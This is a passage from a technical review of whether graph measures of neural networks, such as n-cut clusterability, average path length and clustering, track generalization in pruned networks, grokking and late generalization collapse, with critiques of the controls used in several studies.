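Dividing the n-cut by the number of groups gives the average share of a group's edge weight that leaves the group, which is 33% here. Trying every possible grouping would take far too long in a real network, so researchers use an algorithm called spectral clustering to find a good one.

*Pruned Neural Networks are Surprisingly Modular* trained ten MLPs with four hidden layers of 256 neurons on each dataset, pruning them during the second half of training until 10% of the weights remained. It then divided each network's neurons into four groups and compared the resulting n-cut with those of 320 shuffled versions of the network.

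| Dataset | Test accuracy | Mean n-cut | Mean n-cut of shuffles | Networks below all their shuffles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothes) | 89.3% | 1.88 | 1.99 | 10 of 10 |
| MNIST | 98.4% | 2.00 | 2.04 | 7 of 10 |
| CIFAR-10, in greyscale | 41.5% | 2.06 | 2.00 | 1 of 10 |

(For MNIST, the text of the paper gives two-thirds, while its table gives 0.7.)

On CIFAR-10, five of the ten networks were less clusterable than all of their shuffled versions. This should almost never happen by chance, so these networks were no more random than the others, and their weights were arranged in a way that made the networks harder to divide. Training evidently affects clusterability, but not always in the same direction, even among networks with the same architecture and data.

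The shuffles also show that the drop in n-cut during training came mostly from pruning and the new distribution of weight sizes. At initialization, the n-cuts of 200 networks were all between 2.3 and 2.45. The trained MNIST networks averaged 2.00 and their shuffles averaged 2.04, so roughly nine tenths of the drop remained after shuffling removed the arrangement of the weights. For Fashion-MNIST, the figure was more than three quarters. Comparing trained networks only with their initial state would therefore be misleading, because it would suggest that training had clearly moved the weights towards separate groups.

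The remaining difference was small. In the MNIST networks, about 50% of a group's edge weight went outside the group, compared with 51% in the shuffled networks. The paper describes the trained networks as still rather monolithic.

### Different training, similar accuracy, different n-cuts

The 2020 paper has a notice that it is superseded by later work, including the study by Filan and colleagues. That study repeated the experiments with 12 groups and 50 shuffles, and compared several ways of training, including dropout and L1 and L2 penalties. Dropout switches off random neurons at each training step. An L1 penalty is proportional to the absolute sizes of the weights, and an L2 penalty to their squares. The table gives the results for pruned MLPs on MNIST, with five networks in each row.

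| Training | Test accuracy | Mean n-cut | Mean n-cut of shuffles | Networks below all their shuffles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No regularization | 98.4% | 8.88 | 9.18 | 5 of 5 |
| Dropout | 97.9% | 8.35 | 9.25 | 5 of 5 |
| L1 penalty | 98.1% | 10.06 | 2.72 | 0 of 5 |
| L2 penalty | 98.2% | 8.34 | 8.60 | 3 of 5 |

All four training methods gave about the same accuracy, although the networks made different mistakes and so didn't compute exactly the same function. Their n-cuts ranged from 8.34 to 10.06. The networks trained with dropout had practically the same n-cut as those trained with the L2 penalty, but only the dropout networks were far below their shuffled versions. An n-cut of 8.3 can thus reflect the arrangement of the weights in one network and mostly their sizes in another.

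The L2 results need some caution because the reported networks are a selected subset of those trained. Some networks had an n-cut near zero because a few small groups of neurons had become almost disconnected, and Filan and colleagues retrained until this no longer happened.

Shuffled versions of the L1 networks were much easier to divide than the trained networks. A likely reason is that the L1 penalty leaves only a few large weights. Training has to join these into routes from input to output, while shuffling scatters them into pieces that are easy to separate. A trained network can therefore differ greatly from its shuffled versions just because shuffling stops it from working.

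Starting weights had an even larger effect than the training method. Before training some networks, the researchers randomly gave each hidden neuron one of ten tags, then strengthened the weights between neurons with the same tag and weakened the others. After training and pruning on MNIST, these networks had a mean n-cut of 5.75 and a test accuracy of 98.3%, compared with 8.88 and 98.4% for ordinary networks.

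Comparing networks with their shuffles can also reverse the ranking of two tasks. In one pair of tasks, each example was two Fashion-MNIST images side by side. In the first task, both images belonged to the same class, which was the answer. In the second, the classes were independent, and the answer was their sum modulo 10. The researchers expected the second task to produce more separate groups, because the network could process each image separately before combining the results. The pruned networks for the second task had the higher n-cut, at 8.64 compared with 8.45. But their shuffles also had a higher n-cut, and relative to the shuffles these networks were slightly more clusterable, by 0.41 compared with 0.35.

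The result also depends on the number of groups. Most of the pruned MNIST and Fashion-MNIST networks scored below all 320 of their shuffles with 4, 7 or 10 groups, but none of the 40 networks did with two. A study that tested only two groups would have reached the opposite conclusion. The choice of threshold could likewise reverse a conclusion about L or C.

The experiments with random labels are the most relevant to grokking. Filan and colleagues trained MLPs on images of pure noise with random labels, so there was nothing to generalize. With 60,000 images, the networks learned nothing, and after pruning their n-cuts matched those of their shuffles. With 3,000 images, the networks trained without dropout memorized every label, and each of the ten had a lower n-cut than all of its shuffles. In the earlier version of the experiment, which used four groups, the memorizing networks had a mean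 n-cut of 1.88, the same as that of the networks trained on Fashion-MNIST.

Clusterability in these networks therefore followed successful fitting of the training data, whether or not the network could generalize. Something similar could be true of L and C. The grokking results alone can't rule this out, because long training and weight decay continue while the networks learn to generalize.

The results for other architectures were mixed. After pruning, small convolutional networks tended to be less clusterable than their shuffles. Six large networks trained on ImageNet were each more clusterable than at least 99 of their 100 shuffles, but the differences were sometimes tiny. ResNet-50, for example, had an n-cut of 4.125, compared with 4.185 for its shuffles. That difference is about 60 times the standard deviation of the shuffles' n-cuts but only 1.4% of the n-cut, so the size of a difference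 is worth reporting as well as its significance.

### How training selects among equivalent networks

A defender of L and C could reply that training may consistently produce some of the networks that compute a function more often than others. L and C could then be reliable signs of learning in practice, even though the function doesn't determine them.

Weight decay does favor some rescaled versions of a network over others. For neuron B2, the squares of the incoming weights add up to 0.69 and those of the outgoing weights to 1.31, for a total of 2.00. Multiplying the incoming weights by a and dividing the outgoing weights by a changes the total to 0.69a² + 1.31/a². For a = 4, the total is 11.1, so weight decay would strongly penalize that version. The minimum is 1.90, at a = 1.17, where the two sums of squares are equal. B2 still has its original edges in the layered graph at that scaling.

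Theiss and colleagues prove a more general result for hidden activity. They consider the versions of a one-hidden-layer network that compute the same function with the smallest sum of squared weights. Under certain conditions, these all have the same pattern of similarity between responses, even if their widths differ. Each feature counts in that pattern in proportion to its contribution to the function. This supports the reply by showing that a measure the function does not determine can become informative once we know how training selects among equivalent networks. However, the result is about activations rather than graphs of weights, and real training may stop before it reaches the minimum.

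In linear layers, weight decay often doesn't favor one set of weights over another that computes the same function. In the 3 × 3 example, the change replaces the graph's six edges with twelve different ones, but the squares of the weights still add up to 6. This sum also stays the same whenever R is a rotation or reflection. For such an R, if the starting weights are normally distributed with equal variance in each matrix, plain gradient descent with weight decay is equally likely to produce either version.

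Minegishi and colleagues used AdamW, which adjusts the step for each weight according to that weight's past gradients. This breaks the symmetry, so AdamW may produce some versions more often than others, and L and C could then depend on the choice of optimizer. Training the same network with plain gradient descent, or with the two linear matrices merged from the start, would show whether L still rises and C still falls when the network generalizes.

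The reply therefore seems reasonable for a fixed training setup. If L rises at the moment of generalization in every run, it can be a useful indicator in that setup, even though L can also change while the learned function stays the same. But the evidence for this is purely empirical, and we can't assume that it carries over to another optimizer, penalty or architecture. Even in the grokking network, L fell slightly when edge-popup improved test accuracy without changing the weights.

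Most of the controls that would settle these questions need no further training, because they only rearrange weights that the researchers already have. A sound study of L and C in trained networks would report:

- the exact construction of the graph, including how neurons form nodes, how the two directions of a connection combine, the threshold, and the treatment of pairs with no route;
- the density, the number of nodes and the share of pairs with no route at every checkpoint, since in a dense graph L may be just 2 minus the density;
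- results over a range of thresholds;
- values calculated after merging adjacent linear layers and bringing every ReLU neuron to the same scale;
- the spread of L and C over copies of the network that compute the same function, with hidden neurons in random orders and, if the linear layers stay separate, with random rotations between them;
- shuffles within each layer at every checkpoint, along with randomized versions that keep each neuron's degree, and the size of any difference from them;
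- several random starts, for the graph measures as well as for accuracy;
- a comparison network that memorizes its training data without generalizing, trained for as long and with the same optimizer and weight decay;
- for periodicity, the order of the inputs, the size of each neuron's weights, and the values that result from listing the inputs in random order.

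## Whether the structure explains generalization

Minegishi and colleagues claim more than that a network's graph changes while it groks. They argue that a network generalizes late because it takes a long time to find a good set of connections. The argument has three premises:

1. A grokked ticket generalizes with almost no delay.
2. A full network with the same initial weight norm as the ticket still generalizes late.
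3. A network as sparse as the ticket, but with other connections, also generalizes late or not at all.

They conclude that the choice of connections, which they call structure, explains the delay, and that weight norm and sparsity don't.

The first premise has good support. In the modular addition network, the ticket's test accuracy rises at nearly the same time as the full network's training accuracy. The researchers repeated this with three random starts. Tickets also sped up generalization in a one-layer transformer, in an MLP trained on MNIST, and for subtraction, multiplication and a² + b² modulo 67. Pruning 10%, 30%, 50% or 70% of the weights shortened the delay, and pruning 50% shortened it the most. At 90% the ticket no longer generalized.

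### Controls for weight norm

The L1 norm of a network is the sum of the absolute values of its weights, and the L2 norm is the square root of the sum of their squares. Pruning lowers both, so the ticket starts with smaller norms than the full network. The smaller norms alone might shorten the delay, since Liu and colleagues attribute grokking to large initial weights.

To test this, Minegishi and colleagues scaled the full network's initial weights to match the ticket's initial norm, once for the L1 norm and once for the L2 norm. With 60% of the weights pruned and a mask unrelated to the initial weights, the scaling factor would be 0.40 for L1 and 0.63 for L2. Both scaled networks generalized slightly sooner than the original full network, but much later than the ticket.

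The L2 version seems the fairer comparison, because a neuron that keeps 40% of its inputs at full strength receives signals of about the same typical size as one that keeps all of them at 63% strength. The L1 version makes the signals smaller than the ticket's. But both versions scale every layer by the same factor, so the norms of individual layers may not match if the mask keeps a larger share of weights in some layers than in others.

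The control also fixes the norm only at the start. During training, the L2 norms of all the networks fell as test accuracy rose, and they ended up close together (the L1 norms did not). The norm explanation could still hold if the ticket generalizes faster because it reaches the right norm sooner. The experiment shows that an equal starting norm isn't enough for equally fast generalization, but it doesn't rule out a role for the falling norm.

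However, the network has four weight matrices, ReLU neurons and no biases, so halving all the weights divides every score by 16 without changing which score is highest. The overall norm can therefore affect accuracy only by changing how training proceeds.

### Controls for sparsity and timing

To test whether any sparse network would do as well, Minegishi and colleagues compared the ticket with random pruning and with three methods that choose connections before training. SNIP keeps the weights whose removal would change the loss most. GraSP is designed to preserve the gradients that drive learning. SynFlow uses no data and favours weights on strong routes from input to output. All the networks had the same initial weights and pruning rate. The three methods did worse than the full network, and some did worse than random pruning, so a bad choice of connections can apparently lengthen the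 delay.

They also checked whether the ticket benefits from having fewer working neurons. After grokking, neurons with incoming weights of zero accounted for 18.75% of the edges, equivalent to nine of the 48 ReLU neurons. Removing only those edges from the initial network didn't speed up generalization, and restoring them to the ticket hardly slowed it.

Another control would be to shuffle the ticket's mask within each layer. This would preserve the number of connections per layer, which SNIP, GraSP and SynFlow can change. If the shuffled ticket also generalized quickly, the advantage would come from the number of connections in each layer, not from which neurons they join. Swapping edges in pairs would preserve the number of connections per neuron, and so test whether that number explains the advantage.

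The timing control is the closest match to the ticket, because it changes only the epoch of the mask and keeps the network, pruning method and pruning rate the same. In an earlier version of the paper by Minegishi and colleagues, masks from epochs 2,000, 10,000 and 16,000 did not lead to generalization, but a mask from epoch 28,000 did. In the version published in May 2025, the boundary is epoch 25,000, when the full network has finished generalizing.

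This result also limits the claim that structure drives generalization. If good connections formed before the network generalized, a mask from just before the rise in test accuracy should already make a good ticket. The mask from epoch 16,000, where the steepest part of the rise begins, did not make one. However, Swaroop found frequencies and phases in networks that had only just fitted their training data. A magnitude mask may miss such a pattern while it is still faint, because the mask records only which weights are large.

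### Three predictions

If a lack of structure is what keeps the network from generalizing, its connections should settle into their final form as test accuracy rises. The Jaccard distance between successive masks peaks when test accuracy rises fastest, which fits this prediction. The earlier version of the paper instead compared each epoch's mask with the ticket's mask, and found that the two grew more similar in every layer as test accuracy improved. But this similarity must reach 1 at the epoch that supplied the ticket's mask, whatever the network learns, so only the timing of the increase is informative. Both results would also follow if the weights changed quickly for some other reason and the mask changed with them.

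If structure explains generalization, a network that has the right connections should also generalize without weight decay. Minegishi and colleagues raised the pruning rate in steps of one percentage point and found that 81% was the highest rate at which a ticket could still generalize. At that rate, the ticket generalized fully without weight decay. They conclude that weight decay helps a network explore structures and is redundant afterwards. The result fits their account well but depends on a carefully chosen pruning rate.

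The most direct prediction is that changing the mask alone should turn a memorizing network into a generalizing one. The earlier version tested this with edge-popup in networks of one, four, eight and sixteen times the original width, starting either from random weights or from the weights of a network that had memorized its training data for 400 epochs. The narrower networks failed to generalize when started from random weights, but networks of every width succeeded when started from the memorizing weights, and did so sooner than with ordinary training. In the published results, the memorizing network's test accuracy rises to 92% by epoch 2,000 without any change to its weights' values.

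(The earlier version used all 4,489 ordered pairs. Since the order of the inputs makes no difference to this network, memorizing the training pairs would also have given it about 39% of the test pairs, a problem that the published version avoids.)

This experiment is better evidence than the tickets, because the mask doesn't come from a network that has already generalized. The weight norm can't easily explain the result. Pruning lowers the norm, but shrinking all the weights by the same factor would leave every answer the same.

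Edge-popup doesn't change the weights it keeps, but it sets the other 60% to zero and has great freedom in choosing which ones. Minegishi and colleagues cite proofs that pruning a wide enough random network can approximate any given network. Choosing which weights to keep can therefore be as powerful a way of learning as adjusting them, so the method's success doesn't show that structure matters more than weight values. At the original width, the method worked only when it started from the memorizing weights, so those weights already contained something useful. The experiment seems to show that a network can get from memorization to generalization by selecting among its weights, but it doesn't show that ordinary training works the same way.

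### How far the argument by elimination goes

The controls rule out two explanations for generalization, but they don't show that structure is the cause, because at least three other explanations remain: the norm of each layer, the number of connections of each neuron, and the fit between the mask and the initial weights. Frankle and Carbin kept the mask, drew new initial weights, and found that this fit matters for ordinary lottery tickets. The same test on grokked tickets would show how much of the benefit comes from the connections alone.

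Another possibility is that the mask helps because it contains part of the solution. It comes from a network that has already solved the task, so it can record features that the network took 25,000 epochs to develop, and its periodic pattern suggests that it does. For the first two weight matrices alone, a mask that keeps 40% of the weights can encode about 56,000 bits, while the answers to all 1,327 test pairs would take only about 8,000. Training never used those answers, so the mask can't have recorded them directly. The ticket's short delay doesn't include the time it took to obtain the mask.

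Minegishi and colleagues have a good reply to this. They hypothesize that the full network spends the delay searching for what the mask contains, so they would expect the mask to hold a lot of information about the solution. They can show that norm and sparsity are insufficient without ruling out every alternative, and edge-popup provides positive evidence that doesn't depend on elimination. They describe discovering good subnetworks as closely aligned with learning good representations, and don't treat good features as a rival explanation. They also don't reject the work on weight norms, which they see as based on the same idea that simple solutions generalize.

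The reply works for the subnetwork, but not for average path length (L) or clustering (C). Every intervention replaces one whole mask with another, which changes thousands of connections. None changes L or C while holding the mask's other properties fixed, and accuracy improved under edge-popup while L barely changed. The experiments therefore support a causal role for the choice of connections, but show only that L and C correlate with it.

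A direct test would be to generate masks with the same number of connections in each layer but different L and C, and train a network with each. Minegishi et al. recommend a similar approach for future work, in which network structures are sampled according to their graph properties. You et al. did this for image classifiers, but nobody appears to have done it for grokking.

Other researchers have made an indicator part of the training objective. Sharma and colleagues penalized the sum over multi-step routes from inputs to outputs in recurrent networks, and compared this with an L1 penalty on the recurrent weights. They trained ten networks of each kind at each of ten penalty strengths. At its best strength, the route penalty gave a lower test error than the L1 penalty on both tasks, even though it left the weights larger. A strong route penalty also harmed performance much less than a strong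 L1 penalty. Vock and Meisel (2025), in *Critical dynamics governs deep learning*, used a penalty to steer networks towards a state in which signals neither grow nor fade from layer to layer. Accuracy on MNIST improved for all four ways of initializing the weights.

These experiments are closer to a causal test than tracking L and C during training, but they don't isolate one property, because a penalty changes many weights at once. The sum over routes also nearly describes the network's function, so unlike L, it isn't purely structural.

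### Indicators when generalization later collapses

Grokking is a weak test of an indicator of generalization because the network usually generalizes once and stays that way. Anything that drifts in one direction during training will then correlate with test accuracy. If test accuracy later falls while training accuracy stays perfect, a good indicator should reverse direction, unlike a quantity that merely drifts.

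In *Grokking and Generalization Collapse*, Prakash and Martin (2025) made test accuracy fall by training a network for much longer than usual. They trained an MLP with two hidden layers of 200 neurons on 1,000 MNIST images, starting from weights eight times the normal size. Test accuracy without weight decay peaked after about a million steps and had fallen to about 50% by ten million, but it fell only slightly with a weight decay of 0.01.

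In a follow-up, *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking*, Prakash and Martin (2026) found a similar fall in test accuracy in a one-layer transformer trained on addition mod 113. They describe accuracy as collapsing to chance, which would be less than 1%, but it averaged 68% after the collapse and was 60% at a separately analysed checkpoint.

Several indicators that accompany grokking failed to reverse in the MNIST network:

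- The weight norm rose throughout the run without weight decay, both while the network began to generalize and while it stopped. As in Golechha's experiments, grokking didn't need a falling norm.
- Activation sparsity, the share of neuron outputs below a threshold, dipped slightly near peak accuracy and then kept rising. The same dip appeared with weight decay, where accuracy stayed high.
- Absolute weight entropy fell sharply during the collapse. Golechha had proposed a sharp fall as a sign of generalization.
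- Local circuit complexity, which measures how much the outputs change when 10% of the weights are set to zero, stayed low during the collapse.

Weight entropy probably behaves this way because a few very large weights can pull it down, whatever the network has learned. The entropy is calculated by summing −|w| log |w| over all weights, without first converting them to shares of a total. A weight adds at most 0.37 to this sum, and lowers it if the weight's magnitude is greater than 1. After the collapse, one weight in the first layer was about −14.8, which alone contributes about −40.

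Prakash and Martin favour the heavy-tail exponent. To calculate it for a layer, they use WeightWatcher, a software tool that Martin wrote. It multiplies the weight matrix by its transpose, finds the eigenvalues of the product and fits a power law to the largest ones. A low exponent means that a few eigenvalues are far larger than the rest. According to the theory they use, an exponent of 2 is ideal and lower values indicate overfitting.

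They also count "correlation traps" by shuffling all the entries of a weight matrix and looking for eigenvalues much larger than a random matrix should have. The table gives both measures, along with the share of the transformer embedding's power at its six strongest frequencies (three conjugate pairs).

| Measure | Before grokking | At peak accuracy | After collapse |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST: mean exponent | 4.0 | 2.9 | 1.1 |
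| MNIST: traps in first layer | 0 | 0 or 1 | 7.5 |
| Modular addition: test accuracy | 40% | 97% | 68% |
| Modular addition: mean exponent | 4.1 | 2.0 | 3.9 |
| Modular addition: traps per layer | 0 | 0 | 4.9 |
| Modular addition: power at six frequencies | 28% | 89% | 12% |

The exponent distinguishes all three stages on MNIST, but its value at peak accuracy is well above the ideal of 2. On modular addition it fell to 2 and then rose almost to its starting value, so an exponent near 4 could mean either that the network hasn't generalized yet or that it no longer generalizes as well. The rule that values below 2 indicate overfitting also fails on modular addition, because four of the eight layers had an exponent below 2 at peak accuracy and none did after the collapse.

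Prakash and Martin acknowledge that the fit is unreliable after the collapse, and that the relation between particular values and performance depends on context. They also report that two of OpenAI's open-weight language models have many layers with values below 2. They suggest this may harm the models, but don't show that it does.

The number of traps was more consistent, rising sharply after the collapse on both tasks. However, for what appears to be the same MNIST experiment, the 2025 study lists one trap in each layer at peak accuracy and the 2026 study lists none. The MNIST network with weight decay ended with three traps although its test accuracy hardly fell, so a few traps don't imply a collapse.

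Traps, the most consistent sign of the collapse in these studies, don't depend on which neurons are connected. A trap is an eigenvalue that stays large after the weights are shuffled, so it must come from the sizes of the weights. Prakash and Martin prove that one extreme weight is enough to produce a trap in a large layer. For the first layer of the MNIST network, their condition requires a weight about 42 times the standard deviation of the others. If the others still had their initial spread, that would be a weight of about 7, and the weight of −14.8 is about twice that size.

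The rise in the embedding's periodicity also reversed. The shares in the table come from three checkpoints, with test accuracies of 13% before grokking, 100% after it and 60% after the collapse. At the last checkpoint, the six frequencies held only 12% of the power, not far above the 5% of a flat spectrum. The embedding was thus less periodic than before grokking, although test accuracy was much higher. In this run, periodicity fell when the network lost generalization, but ordering the three checkpoints by periodicity doesn't give the same ranking as ordering them by accuracy.

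The network seems to have kept using part of the periodic solution. Averaged over all pairs of inputs, its scores still favoured the correct answer and were still strongest at the same six frequencies. In Prakash and Martin's own figures, only 14% of the power in the attention keys (one of the inputs to the attention pattern) was at these frequencies, so the keys had become almost as spread out as the embedding, although Prakash and Martin argue that the keys also stayed tightly confined to the six frequencies.

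Neither study measured L or C. Repeating the runs with those measures could help show whether they track generalization rather than training accuracy, which is perfect both before the network generalizes and after its test accuracy collapses. If L rises for a reason connected to generalization, it should fall again when test accuracy does.

### Graph structure and division of labour

A graph could also be evidence of how a network works if separate groups of neurons did separate parts of the task. In *Graphical Clusterability and Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*, Casper, Hod and colleagues (2022) define local specialization as the degree to which a network has distinct, highly internally connected groups of neurons that perform subtasks. They divide a network's graph into groups, then test separately whether the groups are well divided and whether they are functionally specialized.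 They report that image classifiers, including some trained on ImageNet, are often both highly clusterable and locally specialized.

We need to test the two properties separately because neither implies the other. Suppose we place two copies of a trained network side by side and average their outputs. The hidden neurons form two groups with no connections between them, so the graph divides cleanly. But each group does the whole task, so there is no division of labour. Something less extreme may have happened in the networks that Filan and colleagues trained to memorize random labels. These networks were more clusterable than their shuffled versions, although the task had no meaningful parts to divide.

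A task can also have separate parts without any visible groups in the network's weights. In Sharma and colleagues' averaging task, the 16 inputs belonged to four modules, and the network had to average each module separately. Its 16 hidden neurons were enough to give each module its own group. The hidden-to-hidden weights showed no such groups, but the four modules appeared clearly in the sum over routes from inputs to outputs.

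The same gap appeared in three more tasks, in which the network had to subtract, add or multiply values from different modules. The sum over routes had correlations of 0.99, 0.94 and 0.92 with the ideal map from inputs to outputs, compared with 0.19, 0.10 and 0.03 for the hidden-to-hidden weights alone. The routes also showed when the network used its inputs. When useful signals alternated with noise, only routes of the lengths that carried the signals had the full modular pattern.

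The sum over routes describes what the whole network does, so four modules in that sum need not correspond to four separate groups of neurons. In the averaging task, the missing blocks suggest that the modules share hidden neurons and stay separate because unwanted routes cancel. Grouping neurons by their strongest connections would miss this arrangement.
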